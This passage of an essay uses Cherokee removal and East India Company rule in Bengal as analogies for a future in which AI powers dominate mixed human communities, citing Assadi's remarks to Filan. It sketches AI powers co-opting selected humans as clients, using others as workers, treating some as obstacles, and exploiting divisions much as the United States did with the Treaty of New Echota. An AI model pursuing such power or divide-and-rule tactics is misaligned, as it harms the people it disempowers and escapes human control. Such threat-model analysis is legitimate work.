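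The Cherokees had half a century of treaties with the United States and adopted many of its institutions, but they remained legally separate, so Georgia could write laws that applied only to them. Slow integration therefore seems less important than Assadi's other condition, that humans and AIs be closely mixed.

### Several positions at once

Even the Cherokees did not all move through the same stages. Some had gone west years before the removal. Several hundred in North Carolina lived outside the nation's borders, on land that a white trader, William Holland Thomas, had bought for them in his own name. Most stayed, and their descendants are part of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. They had less formal independence than the nation in Georgia, but a patron whose land title the state respected protected them better than a treaty protected the nation.

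In India, the emperor was living on the lands the treaty had left him when famine killed millions of people in Bengal in 1769 and 1770. The Company kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine.

Humans could be divided in the same way. Assadi told Filan that he expects a future of many political communities with different mixtures of humans and AIs, in which wars and revolutions continue and some people lose their property. An AI power might treat an official well as a client because it wants the official's signature, still need an electrician in the same city as a worker, and see a farmer elsewhere only as an obstacle. People with different patrons might also become enemies.

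These differences would let an AI power choose which humans to deal with. Elias Boudinot, a Cherokee editor who had helped Worcester translate the Bible, came to believe that removal was inevitable and signed the Treaty of New Echota. The Cherokee government had not authorised him or the other signers, but the United States treated the treaty as binding on the whole nation. Opponents of the treaty killed Boudinot in 1839.
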